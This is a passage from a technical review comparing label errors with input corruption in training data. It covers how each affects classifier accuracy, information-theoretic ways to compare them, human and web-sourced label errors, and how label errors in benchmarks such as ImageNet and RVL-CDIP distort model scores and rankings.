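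Hasan and Chu trained five older learners on ten small datasets. They either changed 10% to 50% of the labels at random or added Gaussian noise to the inputs, with a variance of 0.5 or 0.7. They concluded that label noise is more dangerous, but their averages support this only when at least 20% of the labels were changed. With 10% changed, all five learners did better than with either amount of input noise.

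### Experiments on neural networks

In *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022) tested five classifiers, including a small neural network, on three tabular datasets about credit, contraceptive use and telephone customers. They corrupted the labels and inputs separately and scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of a class's members that a classifier finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct.

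On two of the tables, the score fell almost linearly as label errors increased. Most classifiers lost no more than 10% with up to 20% of the training labels wrong. Input errors often did little harm up to a threshold, after which the score fell steeply. The neural network was an exception on the credit table, which has only 1,000 records. A small amount of input noise lowered its score by more than 10%, at least as much as most classifiers lost with 20% of the labels wrong.

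In *Training Data Error Impacts on Deep Neural Networks for Classifying RNA-seq Expressions* (2020), Jain, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues tested a deep convolutional network that classifies tissue samples as tumour or normal. The network takes 60,483 columns of gene activity as input and is about 98% accurate on the original data. They trained it many times on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

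Jain and colleagues flipped labels either at random or only in samples where one gene was active above a threshold. They chose a gene whose activity was closely related to whether the tissue was a tumour. Accuracy fell in both cases, and the two curves were broadly similar. The researchers had expected a larger difference and suspect that having only two classes hid it.

Jain and colleagues found that raising all the gene values by a common percentage did not affect accuracy. They suggest that the model scales by the same factor, and many of the values are zero, so a percentage increase leaves them unchanged. They describe the effect of Gaussian noise inconsistently, writing in the results that the network kept good accuracy but in the conclusion that accuracy declined sharply.

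They also trained a version of the network with an extra output that lets it decline to classify a sample. With half the labels flipped, which leaves no information in the labels of a two-class task, this network declined nearly every sample. With Gaussian noise, it declined about twice as many samples as the ordinary network got wrong. A network with no information about a sample still picks the right one of two classes half the time, so its errors reveal only half of the samples it cannot classify.

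### Why the two percentages have no common unit

A label is a single symbol, and nothing else in the same example can correct it. A photograph contains thousands of numbers, most of them close in value to their neighbours, so if noise ruins one pixel in a dog's brown flank, the surrounding pixels still show that the flank is brown.

Information theory offers one way to put both errors on the same scale. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Naming one of K equally common classes takes log₂ K bits, which is 3.32 bits for ten classes. Symmetric noise at rate d reduces this to

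log₂ K − [d log₂(1/d) + (1 − d) log₂(1/(1 − d))] − d log₂(K − 1)

The part in square brackets is the uncertainty about whether a label is wrong. The last term is the uncertainty about which of the other classes replaced the true one. For ten classes and 20% noise, this gives 3.32 − 0.72 − 0.63 = 1.97 bits, a loss of 41%. The same calculation for other kinds of label noise gives:

| Classes | Label errors | Bits in a correct label | Bits left | Share lost |
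|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% symmetric | 3.32 | 1.97 | 41% |
| 10 | 60% symmetric | 3.32 | 0.45 | 86% |
| 10 | 50% swapped between partner classes | 3.32 | 2.32 | 30% |
| 2 | 20% symmetric | 1.00 | 0.28 | 72% |

Flipping a fifth of the labels therefore destroys a much larger share of the label information in a two-class task, such as the cancer network's, than in CIFAR-10.

A classifier's accuracy gives a rough estimate of how much a photograph reveals about its class, which nobody can calculate exactly. In the experiment by Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues, networks correctly classified about 92% of clean test images, and about 91% of images with a fifth of the pixels corrupted if the training set had included some such images. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the other nine classes, the predictions contain 2.67 and 2.60 bits about the true class, respectively. Corrupting 20% of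 the pixels therefore removed about 0.07 bits, or 2% to 3% of the information the network could extract, whereas flipping 20% of the labels removes 41% of the information in the labels.

Two kinds of input noise with the same stated strength can differ. Tahmassebpur and colleagues tested noise that replaces each pixel with probability p, and noise that blends every pixel with a random number in the proportions 1 − p and p. Suppose p is 0.5 and the pixels and the noise have the same variance. In the blend, the original image and the noise are equally strong. With replacement, for a learner that averages over many pixels, the random part has three times the variance of the part that follows the original image.

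### Ways to match the doses

Comparing label errors and input distortions at equal shares of damaged examples is simple and suits someone who wants to know how many records to check, but a label is either right or wrong, while an image can be anything from slightly grainy to unreadable. If random pixels replace the whole image, the network loses a useful example but learns little that is harmful. This fits Rolnick and colleagues' finding that adding images of random pixels did not lower accuracy. A wrong label also takes away a useful example, and it pushes the network towards the wrong class. At equal shares, random label flips should therefore do more harm than random input damage of any strength. This argument does not hold when the damage depends on the class, for example when a faulty camera took most of the dog photographs.

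Matching label errors and input distortions by the information lost takes the strength of the damage into account. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) provides a general framework for such comparisons by treating every kind of corruption as a table of probabilities. For labels, this table is the transition matrix, and for inputs it gives the probability of each distorted image given each clean one. When data is damaged in two steps, multiplying the tables for the two steps gives the table for the whole process.

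Equal losses of information can have very different effects on accuracy. If half the labels are swapped between partner classes, each label keeps 2.32 bits of information about the true class, enough to tell which of five pairs an image belongs to. Choosing within the pair is a random guess, so the best accuracy is 50%. With 60% symmetric noise, only 0.45 bits remain, but the true class is still the most common label, so a learner with enough examples can classify every image correctly.

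Yang and Weng (2025), in *Detecting Mislabeled and Corrupted Data via Pointwise Mutual Information*, score individual examples in the same unit. The score is the logarithm of the label's probability given the input, divided by its probability across all inputs. With ten classes and 20% symmetric noise, a clear photograph of a dog has the label "dog" with probability 0.8, compared with 0.1 overall, so a correct label scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A wrong label has a probability of 0.022 and scores −2.2 bits. The average over correct and wrong labels is the 1.97 bits calculated above. An unreadable image scores about zero whatever its label, because it doesn't make any class more likely than another.

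Yang and Weng tested the idea on MNIST with errors in both the labels and the inputs. With corrupted labels, training on high-scoring examples improved accuracy by up to 15% over a random selection. The method also kept images with harmless changes and filtered out corrupted ones.

Label errors and input distortions can be compared by finding the share of wrong labels that reduces accuracy as much as a given amount of input distortion. Hasan and Chu's averages allow a rough calculation. The random forest, a vote among many decision trees, scored 0.77 with Gaussian input noise of variance 0.5, 0.81 with 10% of the labels flipped, and 0.73 with 20% flipped. The input noise therefore lowered its score about as much as flipping 15% of the labels would. For the other four learners, the equivalent is between 14% and 16%. These figures agree closely, but Hasan and Chu used different software for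 the two kinds of noise, which may account for part of the difference in scores.

Any equivalence between a rate of label errors and an amount of input damage holds only for one training procedure. Wrong labels reduce accuracy far more when training runs to the end than when it stops early, so the equivalent amount of input damage would change greatly with the stopping point.

### Distorted images that cause wrong labels

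All these studies treat the two errors as separate. Islam and colleagues link them by letting classifiers label distorted inputs, and they used this method to build a benchmark called CILN, for corruption-induced label noise. They create each version of a dataset as follows:

1. Choose a distortion, such as fog, and usually one of three severities.
2. Optionally, keep only the examples that every classifier in a pool labels correctly before the distortion. They call this a clean start.
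3. Distort every remaining example.
4. Have each classifier in the pool assign probabilities to the classes, and store the average as an uncertain label.
5. For experiments that need a single label, pick one classifier at random for each example and use its prediction.

| Dataset | Classifiers in the pool | Versions | Labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 45 | 8.3% to 75.0% |
| MNIST | 4 | 30 | 5.9% to 71.5% |
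| Adult (census records) | 5 | 15 | 14.7% to 26.3% |

The pools mix different designs, which for CIFAR-10 include two convolutional networks, a vision transformer and CLIP. The distortions of the Adult table are missing values, added noise and numbers multiplied by 10, 100 or 1,000, as if someone had used the wrong unit.

To check that the errors depend on the individual example, Islam and colleagues measured how far each example's label probabilities were from the average for its class. This distance is zero for class-conditional noise but was above zero in every version. It usually grew with severity at first, then levelled off or fell, because very strong distortions make many images look alike to the classifiers.

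The errors often collected in one class, which Islam and colleagues call an attractor. The pool labelled many CIFAR-10 images "frog" under strong pixel noise and often chose "cat" under blur. On MNIST, noise shifted labels towards 8 and rotation towards 2. With moderate Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, the share of images labelled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the images with that label were frogs.

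### Comparison with human labels

Islam and colleagues compared their CIFAR-10 labels with CIFAR-10H, a dataset that records how human annotators divided their votes on CIFAR-10 images. They also tested PL-IDN, an older benchmark by Gu and colleagues in which imperfect classifiers label undistorted images. They used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets that do not overlap.

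At noise rates near 11%, the distance from the human labels was 0.13 to 0.15 for the CILN versions and 0.18 for PL-IDN. Near 48%, it was 0.49 to 0.51 for CILN and 0.74 for PL-IDN. The ten versions closest to the human labels all used mild weather or digital distortions, such as frost, fog or compression.

The distance is smaller for mild distortions partly because people mostly agree on CIFAR-10 images, so any version with few label errors is close to their votes. The comparison at matched noise rates avoids this problem. But Islam and colleagues caution that CIFAR-10H does not show how people would label severely distorted images, so the results for heavy noise are weak evidence that the errors resemble human ones.

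### Training methods at matched noise rates

Islam and colleagues then trained networks on the CIFAR-10 labels with ordinary training, with Co-teaching, which selects examples with a small loss, and with DivideMix. DivideMix sorts the examples into a low-loss and a high-loss group, treats the high-loss group as unlabelled and lets the networks guess its labels. The researchers trained each method on the original images with the wrong labels, and also on the distorted images with the same labels. The table gives accuracy on clean test images, averaged over three runs, and all but one of its accuracy columns are for training on the original images:

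| Source of the labels | Labels wrong | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, distorted images | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL-IDN, low | 10.8% | 84.4% | – | 85.6% | 69.2% |
| Mild frost | 10.1% | 85.0% | 84.6% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| PL-IDN, medium | 19.4% | 79.1% | – | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| Moderate snow | 19.4% | 78.9% | 80.8% | 84.3% | 67.6% |
| PL-IDN, high | 47.8% | 63.3% | – | 65.8% | 57.8% |
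| Severe loss of contrast | 47.3% | 59.1% | 51.4% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| Moderate Gaussian noise | 49.2% | 60.6% | 61.3% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
| Moderate glass blur | 64.6% | 41.2% | 47.8% | 21.4% | 29.9% |

The two columns for ordinary training allow a nearly direct comparison of the two errors on a deep network. Wrong labels account for most of the fall in accuracy. With 10% to 20% wrong labels, also distorting the images changed accuracy by at most two points. At higher rates, the effect of distortion ranged from a loss of 8 points with low contrast to a gain of 7 with glass blur. The gain may occur because a wrong label can suit the distorted image. For example, a network that sees a blurred bird labelled "frog" can learn that such blurs are frogs without learning that clear birds are frogs.

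At low and medium noise rates, Co-teaching beat ordinary training on both benchmarks. Near 48% noise, it still beat ordinary training on PL-IDN but fell about 16 points behind on the CILN versions. Islam and colleagues explain that a wrong label that looks plausible for the distorted image is easy to learn, so its loss is small and Co-teaching keeps it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because with Gaussian noise Co-teaching did about equally poorly whether it trained on the distorted images (44.7%) or the original ones (44.9%).

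Attractor classes can explain both results. Based on the figures for moderate Gaussian noise, an average image of a class other than frog has its true label with a probability of about 0.48, the label "frog" with 0.27 and each remaining label with 0.03. A network whose outputs match these probabilities has a loss of 0.7 on the true label, 1.3 on "frog" and 3.5 on each of the others. Co-teaching can easily discard the scattered errors because their loss is high, but it will keep many of the images wrongly labeled "frog".

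The evidence against DivideMix is less clear. With only about 10% of labels wrong, it already trailed ordinary training by 13 to 15 points on both benchmarks, so something besides the attractors must have reduced its accuracy. With a clean start, Co-teaching still scored only 46% to 47% with low contrast or Gaussian noise, so images that were ambiguous before the distortion did not cause its failure. Islam and colleagues trained these methods only on CIFAR-10, and they note that a different pool of classifiers might have produced different attractors.

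## Mistakes that arise naturally in datasets

Most controlled experiments use artificial label flips, because finding natural errors means paying people to check the labels. Two groups paid for this checking. One found that networks lost less accuracy to wrong labels from web searches than to random flips, while the other found that they lost more to human annotators' mistakes than to artificial errors with the same transition matrix.

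### Wrong labels from web searches

Jiang and colleagues started from two clean datasets. Mini-ImageNet has 100 everyday classes, and Stanford Cars has 196 classes of cars, sorted by make, model and year, with only 8,144 training images. For each class they collected images through Google, mostly by searching for the class name, and removed near-duplicates of the test images. Three to five workers checked each image's label. The workers made 800,000 judgements in all and found 54,400 wrongly labelled images for Mini-ImageNet and 12,629 for Stanford Cars.

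To reach a given noise rate, they took that share of the images out of each class and put wrongly labelled web images in their place. For comparison, they flipped the same share of labels to random other classes. They did this at ten rates from 0% to 80% and trained Inception-ResNet-v2, a large convolutional network, either from scratch or starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Peak accuracy on clean test images, averaged over the ten rates, was:

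| Training | Dataset | Random flips | Web errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Mini-ImageNet | 58.3% | 64.9% |
| From scratch | Stanford Cars | 53.8% | 77.7% |
| Pretrained | Mini-ImageNet | 82.3% | 81.6% |
| Pretrained | Stanford Cars | 70.0% | 82.4% |

The gap between flips and web errors grew with the noise rate. For networks trained from scratch, the results at five of the ten rates were:

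| Labels wrong | Cars, flips (peak) | Cars, web (peak) | Mini-ImageNet, flips (peak / final) | Mini-ImageNet, web (peak / final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.5% | 90.8% | 73.1% / 72.8% | 70.9% / 68.5% |
| 20% | 69.9% | 84.9% | 63.0% / 58.0% | 68.3% / 60.3% |
| 40% | 40.4% | 77.4% | 56.9% / 43.5% | 64.5% / 54.7% |
| 60% | 9.1% | 66.2% | 44.6% / 26.0% | 57.6% / 49.0% |
| 80% | 3.1% | 43.3% | 25.9% / 14.0% | 48.8% / 39.8% |

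Stanford Cars has about 42 training images per class, so a noise rate of 60% leaves about 17 correct ones. Both versions of the dataset lose the same number of correct images, so this loss cannot explain why one network reached 66% accuracy and the other 9%.

Pretraining removed the gap in peak accuracy on Mini-ImageNet, probably because the dataset's classes come from ImageNet and the network had already learned them from clean labels. Continued training still lowered accuracy far more with flips. At a noise rate of 60%, the pretrained network fell from a peak of 80.5% to 40.9% with flips, but only from 78.6% to 70.3% with web errors. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned seven pretrained architectures on data with web errors, those that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to do better, with correlations of 0.91 on Mini-ImageNet and 0.88 on Stanford Cars. The researchers found no such link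 for networks trained from scratch.

In *Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels*, Jiang and Yang (2020) found only a small fall from peak to final accuracy when the label errors came from the web. They interpret this as a sign that networks may not learn general patterns first on such data, and therefore warn that early stopping may not help. It made almost no difference on Stanford Cars, but on Mini-ImageNet with 40% noise, stopping at the peak still gave accuracy about 10 points higher than training to the end. The fall may also be small because memorising web errors does less harm.

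Training methods designed for noisy labels helped much less with web errors. MentorMix, developed by Jiang and colleagues, blends pairs of training images and their labels, favouring low-loss images as partners. On Mini-ImageNet, it raised the average peak accuracy of networks trained from scratch by 12.6 points with flips but only 2.1 with web errors. Web errors left less accuracy to recover, but that only partly explains the difference. With 80% web errors, MentorMix gained 1.4 points, less than the 3.4 it gained with no errors, while with 80% flips it gained 34. MentorNet, an older method that ignores high-loss examples, gained 3.5 points with flips and 0.2 with web errors.

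A likely cause is that many web errors are hard to spot. A Honda Accord looks much like a Honda Civic from the side, so a photograph of one labelled as the other may have a low loss.

### What else changes when a web image replaces a clean one

A random flip changes an image's label, whereas a web error puts a different image under the same label, so comparing them varies the input as well as the kind of mistake. The new image usually resembles the class it is labelled as, and it often belongs to none of the dataset's classes. For example, the wrong images for "ladybug" include flies and other insects that Mini-ImageNet has no class for.

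This probably makes web errors less harmful. A ladybug labelled "truck" conflicts with the correctly labelled ladybugs, and the network is tested on ladybugs. It isn't tested on flies, so a fly labelled "ladybug" should do less harm, and may even teach the network that ladybugs are small insects. This explanation fits Rolnick and colleagues' dilution experiments, in which unrelated images with random labels did about half as much damage.

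To test one part of the confound, the difference between web photographs and the original ones, Jiang and colleagues built versions of both datasets entirely from web images, with correct and incorrect labels. For each version they measured the standard deviation of final accuracy across the ten noise rates, which is large when noise does a lot of damage. On Stanford Cars, trained from scratch, it was 35 points with flips, 15 with the original web errors and 13 when all the images came from the web. The source of the photographs therefore does not explain the difference. The test does not show how much of the remainder comes from images outside the class list and how much from wrong images that resemble the right ones.

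The results support the claim that a given share of errors in datasets collected from the web does less harm than the same share of random label flips. They don't show that a person's mistake in labeling an image does less harm than a random flip of the same image's label.

### Human labels for the CIFAR images

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, kept the images fixed and collected new labels. They posted the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images on Mechanical Turk in sets of ten, paid three cents per set plus bonuses, and had three different workers label each image. They did not reject any answers for being wrong, only workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern. The result, CIFAR-10N, has several sets of labels:

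- Aggregate: the majority vote of the three workers, with 9.0% of labels wrong.
- Random 1, 2 and 3: the first, second or third worker's label, with 17.2%, 18.1% and 17.6% wrong.
- Worst: a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one, with 40.2% wrong.

For CIFAR-100N, one worker labeled each image by choosing a broad group and then one of the 100 classes. 40.2% of the final labels were wrong.

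The mistakes were far from uniform. Workers confused trucks and automobiles 25% to 30% of the time and were more likely to call a truck an automobile than the reverse. In CIFAR-100N, workers chose the label "man" at least 750 times and "streetcar" about 200 times, although each class has 500 images. Some labels counted as wrong were not really mistakes. Many photographs of flatfish show a man holding the fish, and workers tended to label them "man", so the 40.2% somewhat overstates the error rate.

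The published rates also show that workers made mistakes on the same images. If the three workers' errors had been independent, 44% of the CIFAR-10 images would have had at least one wrong label, but only 40.2% did. All three workers gave the same label to 60.3% of the images, and all three gave the official label to 59.8%. They therefore agreed on a different label for the other 0.5%, about 240 images, and some of those images' official labels may be wrong.

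Wei and colleagues tested whether errors depended on the image and not only on its class. They split each class into five clusters of similar images and measured how often each cluster's labels changed to each other class. These rates varied between clusters far more than under artificial noise with the same transition matrix (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶).

They then trained a 34-layer ResNet on the human labels and on artificial labels with the same transition matrix. The images, the noise rate and the rates for each pair of classes were all equal, so only the choice of which images carried the wrong labels differed. Ordinary training with cross-entropy gave these accuracies, where the last column adds the reported gap to the accuracy with human labels:

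| Label set | Labels wrong | Human errors | Artificial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original labels | – | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10N, aggregate | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10N, random 1 | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100, original labels | – | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR-100N | 40.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

On CIFAR-10, at a noise rate of 9%, human errors lowered accuracy by about 5 points and artificial ones by less than 1. This difference fits the theory that errors concentrated among similar images do more harm than scattered ones. Wei and colleagues also found that the network memorised wrong labels more easily when they came from people. On CIFAR-100 the difference was small.

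The worst set exaggerates the problem because it picks out the images that confuse people, and no ordinary annotation project would produce it. The aggregate and random sets are more realistic and show the same pattern.

Some methods closed the gap in accuracy between human and artificial errors. DivideMix, which did poorly on the CILN benchmark, reached 95.0% on the aggregate set, 95.2% on random 1 and 92.6% on the worst set, within half a point of its accuracy with artificial errors. The extra harm from human errors on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from ordinary training and some simpler remedies, not from an unavoidable loss of information.

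The web study and the CIFAR study are compatible. Jiang and colleagues compared web errors with flips spread evenly over all classes, and the images also differed between the two conditions. Wei and colleagues changed only which images carried the errors, so their experiment is the cleaner test of whether class-conditional flips can stand in for human mistakes. They found that on CIFAR-10 these flips reduced accuracy less than human mistakes did.

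### Finding wrong labels with a trained network

Checking every label by hand is rarely affordable. Confident learning, a method that *Confident Learning* (2019) introduced, uses a trained network to pick out the labels most worth checking. It works as follows:

1. Split the dataset into parts, and for each part train a network on the others. Every example then gets class probabilities from a network that has not seen its label.
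2. For each class, average the probability of that class over all the examples labelled with it. This average is the class's threshold.
3. If an example's probability for some class reaches that class's threshold, count the example as truly belonging to it. If it reaches several thresholds, use the most probable of those classes.
4. Arrange the counts in a table of recorded labels against likely true labels, and scale the table to the size of the dataset. The share of examples off the diagonal is the estimated noise rate.
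5. Flag that share of the examples, starting with those whose recorded label is least probable compared with the best alternative.

Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for "dog" and 0.6 for "wolf", which the network is less sure about. If the network gives a photograph labelled "dog" a probability of 0.65 for "wolf" and 0.3 for "dog", the photograph counts as a wolf. With a threshold of 0.9 for both classes, it would count as neither.

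Confident learning assumes that the noise is class-conditional and that most labels are right, since the network learns from the labels it is meant to check. On CIFAR-10, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) describes a mismatch between the errors it flags and those that people recognise.

### Error rates in test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied confident learning to ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. Five Mechanical Turk workers then looked at each flagged example, or at a sample of them for the two largest datasets. An example counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with the recorded label. The results for seven of the datasets were:

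| Test set | Examples | Flagged | Confirmed wrong | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet (validation) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 7,532 | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 20,371 | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

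QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million quick sketches, had the highest error rate, about 10%. The average over the ten datasets was 3.3%. Both figures are lower bounds, because nobody checked the examples that the method did not flag.

Experts reviewed 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images and found errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of the validation images were unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues estimate that close to 20% of the validation labels have a problem, more than three times their first estimate.

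Much of that 20% consists of images with several correct labels, one of which is the recorded label, such as a photo of a desk with a computer and a mouse. Excluding these images, the expert review implies an error rate of about 9%. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairly close figure from re-annotating all 50,000 validation images. Seven trained annotators, aided by suggestions from image models, drew a box around every object that a viewer notices at once. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that show no object from the 1,000 classes. A third of all images had more than one valid label.

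The measured error rate depends on who checks the labels. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared this re-annotation with an independent one from 2020 and found that 11.1% of the labels are wrong according to the newer annotations and 15.7% according to the older ones. The two agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of the images.

The most thorough audit covers RVL-CDIP, a standard test for sorting scanned documents into 16 types such as letters, invoices and resumes. The pages come from lawsuits against tobacco companies. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) had seven student volunteers inspect all 400,000 pages over about two years, and a project leader reviewed every doubtful case. They found errors in about 10.5% of the labels. Half of the mislabeled pages fit none of the 16 types, over a third belong to a different type, and the rest fit several.

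The label error rate ranged from 1.5% for resumes to 31.3% for letters. Of the relabeled letters, 84% were memos, which resembles pair noise. Larson and Leach explain that confident learning works badly here because a network trained on these labels learns to classify some memos as letters. It then confidently agrees with the wrong labels, so the method doesn't flag them.

### How random errors in test labels lower the score

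Suppose a model's true accuracy is A, a share e of the test labels is wrong, and there are K classes. If the errors are symmetric and have nothing to do with the model's mistakes, the measured accuracy is

score = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e/(K − 1)

This is Toner and Storkey's formula for noisy validation labels, written in terms of accuracy. The second term comes from wrong answers that happen to match a wrong label. With ten classes and 10% wrong labels, a perfect model scores 90%, and a model with 95% true accuracy scores 85.6%. With 1,000 classes the second term is negligible, so the score is almost exactly A(1 − e).

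Solving for A recovers the true accuracy when the error rate is known:

A = (score − e/(K − 1)) / (1 − eK/(K − 1))

Random errors in test labels also shrink the measured accuracy gap between two models. With ten classes and 10% wrong labels, the gap is multiplied by 0.889, so a true lead of 1 point appears as 0.89 points. The ranking of models stays the same if the test set is large, as with noisy validation labels.

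In an experiment with injected training errors, every network is evaluated on the same test set, so mislabeled test examples shrink each absolute drop in accuracy by the same factor. This effect is negligible for MNIST and CIFAR-10, where less than 1% of test labels are known to be wrong.

### Models that have learned the same mistakes

Real test errors are seldom random. The same people usually label the training and test sets in the same way, so a model can learn their mistakes from one and repeat them on the other. Let a be the model's accuracy on correctly labelled test examples. On the mislabelled ones, let m be the share for which it gives the recorded wrong label and c the share for which it gives the true class. Then

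score = (1 − e)a + em

true accuracy = (1 − e)a + ec

The score is e(m − c) too high. A model that repeats the wrong label more often than it finds the right one gets a better score than it deserves. Here are two invented models on a test set with 10% wrong labels:

| | Model that repeats the errors | Model that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on correctly labelled examples | 95% | 95% |
| Gives the recorded wrong label | 80% | 20% |
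| Gives the true class of a mislabelled example | 10% | 70% |
| Score | 93.5% | 87.5% |
| True accuracy | 86.5% | 92.5% |

The worse model leads by 6 points on the test, although it is 6 points less accurate.

Larson and Leach relabelled 1,166 pages in the RVL-CDIP test set and removed pages that had no single correct label, which left 36,446 pages. LayoutLMv3, a model that reads a page's text, layout and image, predicted the original, wrong label for 75.8% of the relabelled pages and the corrected label for 15.7%. The relabelled pages make up 3.2% of the remaining test set, so the original labels overstate the model's accuracy by 3.2% of the 60.1-point difference, or about 1.9 points. A simple linear classifier that counts words predicted the wrong label for 56.8% of the relabelled pages and the corrected label for 34.6%, so the original labels overstate its accuracy by only 0.7 points.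 Part of LayoutLMv3's lead over the linear classifier on the original labels therefore came from reproducing label errors.

The models could predict a page's incorrect label without having seen that page, for several reasons. The labelling errors follow patterns, such as memos labelled as letters. About 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training set, and 92% of the pages carry an identification code, stamped on them for the lawsuits, that reveals where a page was filed. Erasing the codes from the test pages lowered image models' accuracy by 12 to 18 points on pages whose label was ambiguous or had no valid replacement, but by only 2 to 4 points on the others.

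If label errors were random, no model could score above 1 − e, where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong. About 9% of RVL-CDIP's labels are plainly wrong, not counting pages that fit several document types, so the limit would be about 91%. The best published score is 98.8%, which suggests the errors are not random.

Models also reproduce label errors in ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues tested EVA-02, a large vision model trained partly on ImageNet labels, on the 48,114 images that show at least one listed class. The original label is valid for 91.4% of these images, and EVA-02 named a valid class for 96.8% of those, so they can contribute at most 88.5 points to its accuracy on the original labels. That accuracy was 91.3%. The other 2.8 points must come from mislabelled images, so EVA-02 gave the recorded wrong label for about a third of them or more. If the errors were spread randomly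 over the 1,000 classes, its answers would almost never have matched the wrong labels.

Errors in a dataset's labels put models that have not trained on those labels at a disadvantage. When the labels were corrected, EVA-02's accuracy rose by only 0.05 points, to 91.4%, while that of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose language model that also accepts images, rose by 5.1 points, to 77.6%. The correction cut EVA-02's lead from 18.8 points to 13.7. Part of GPT-5.4's gain came from a change in scoring, which now accepts any valid label for an image that shows several objects.

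### Do wrong test labels change rankings?

Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 pretrained ImageNet models before and after removing the label errors they had found in the test images. The overall ranking changed little because few images were affected. But on the mislabelled images with a clear correction, the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet, a large network, fell from first on the original labels to 29th on the corrected ones, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

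They then randomly removed correctly labelled images from the test set to raise the share of mislabelled ones, and scored the models on the corrected labels. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 once the share of originally mislabelled images had risen from 2.9% to about 9%. On CIFAR-10, an increase of 5 percentage points put VGG-11 ahead of the deeper VGG-19. They attribute this to large models being better at learning every pattern in the labels, including those in the mistakes.

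The method used to find the label errors may have exaggerated the reversal in model rankings on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 flagged the images and suggested the corrections, and workers could choose only the recorded label, the suggestion, both or neither. An image therefore received a clear correction only if the ResNet-50 had suggested the right label, which favours networks that resemble it. ResNet-50 rose to second place. Larson and Leach's hand review of RVL-CDIP does not have this problem, and it also shows a stronger model repeating more errors than a simpler one.

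### Test sets made of images that models get wrong

When models score near the top of a test, researchers often build a harder one from the examples that models still get wrong. A correct prediction is scored as an error when the label is wrong, so this selection collects mislabelled examples. Among the relabelled ImageNet validation images, Guo found 1,892 that all 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels got wrong. Of these, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% overall.

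The error rate among the selected images is

θ = πc/f

where π is the error rate of the whole set, f the share of images that survive the selection, and c here the share of mislabelled images that survive. With π = 11.1%, f = 3.8% and θ = 61%, c is about 21%. Only about 1.7% of the correctly labelled images survive, so a mislabelled image is about 12 times as likely to end up in the hard test. Each time the surviving share halved, the error rate rose by a factor of about 1.4.

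Another 26% of the surviving images had a correct label but showed several objects from the class list. Only 11% were correctly labelled images of a single object that no model could name, which is what such a test is meant to contain. The classifiers repeat some label errors, but those images are removed, because an image survives only if no network gives its recorded label.

Published tests built from images that models misclassify can contain many label errors. ImageNet-Hard contains images that CLIP misclassified in all of 324 zoomed crops, and 32% of those taken from ImageNet have no correct label. But scoring models against the classes present in the images changed the best model's accuracy by only 1 percentage point and moved the top ten models by at most two places. For ImageNet-A, people picked out clear images after the misclassified ones were selected, and its label error rate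 is about 10%, no higher than ImageNet's own.

### Training on corrected labels

A hand-corrected training set makes it possible to measure the harm of natural errors directly. Larson and Leach trained the same models on the original and the corrected RVL-CDIP labels. They tested both versions on the corrected test pages and on 1,002 pages of the same document types from other sources:

| Model | Corrected test pages, original training labels | Corrected test pages, corrected training labels | Other sources, original training labels | Other sources, corrected training labels |
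|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (image) | 91.7% | 94.3% | 66.6% | 78.1% |
| DiT (image) | 93.1% | 95.9% | 71.2% | 86.9% |
| BERT (text) | 93.1% | 95.7% | 86.6% | 91.7% |
| LayoutLMv3 (both) | 94.6% | 97.5% | 83.7% | 97.2% |

Errors in about a tenth of the training labels reduced these models' accuracy by 2.6 to 2.9 points on pages from the same archive and by 5 to 16 points on documents from elsewhere. On the documents from elsewhere, almost all of LayoutLMv3's gain from corrected labels came from handwritten pages. It classified between 16% and 31% of those pages correctly when trained on the original labels, and 93% when trained on the corrected ones.

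The corrected training set is also 7% smaller, because Larson and Leach removed pages that fit no type, fit several or remained doubtful. The gains therefore reflect the combined effect of relabelling and removing these pages. Larson and Leach did not flip a tenth of the corrected labels at random for comparison, so the table shows the effect of these particular errors but not how it compares with the effect of injected errors.
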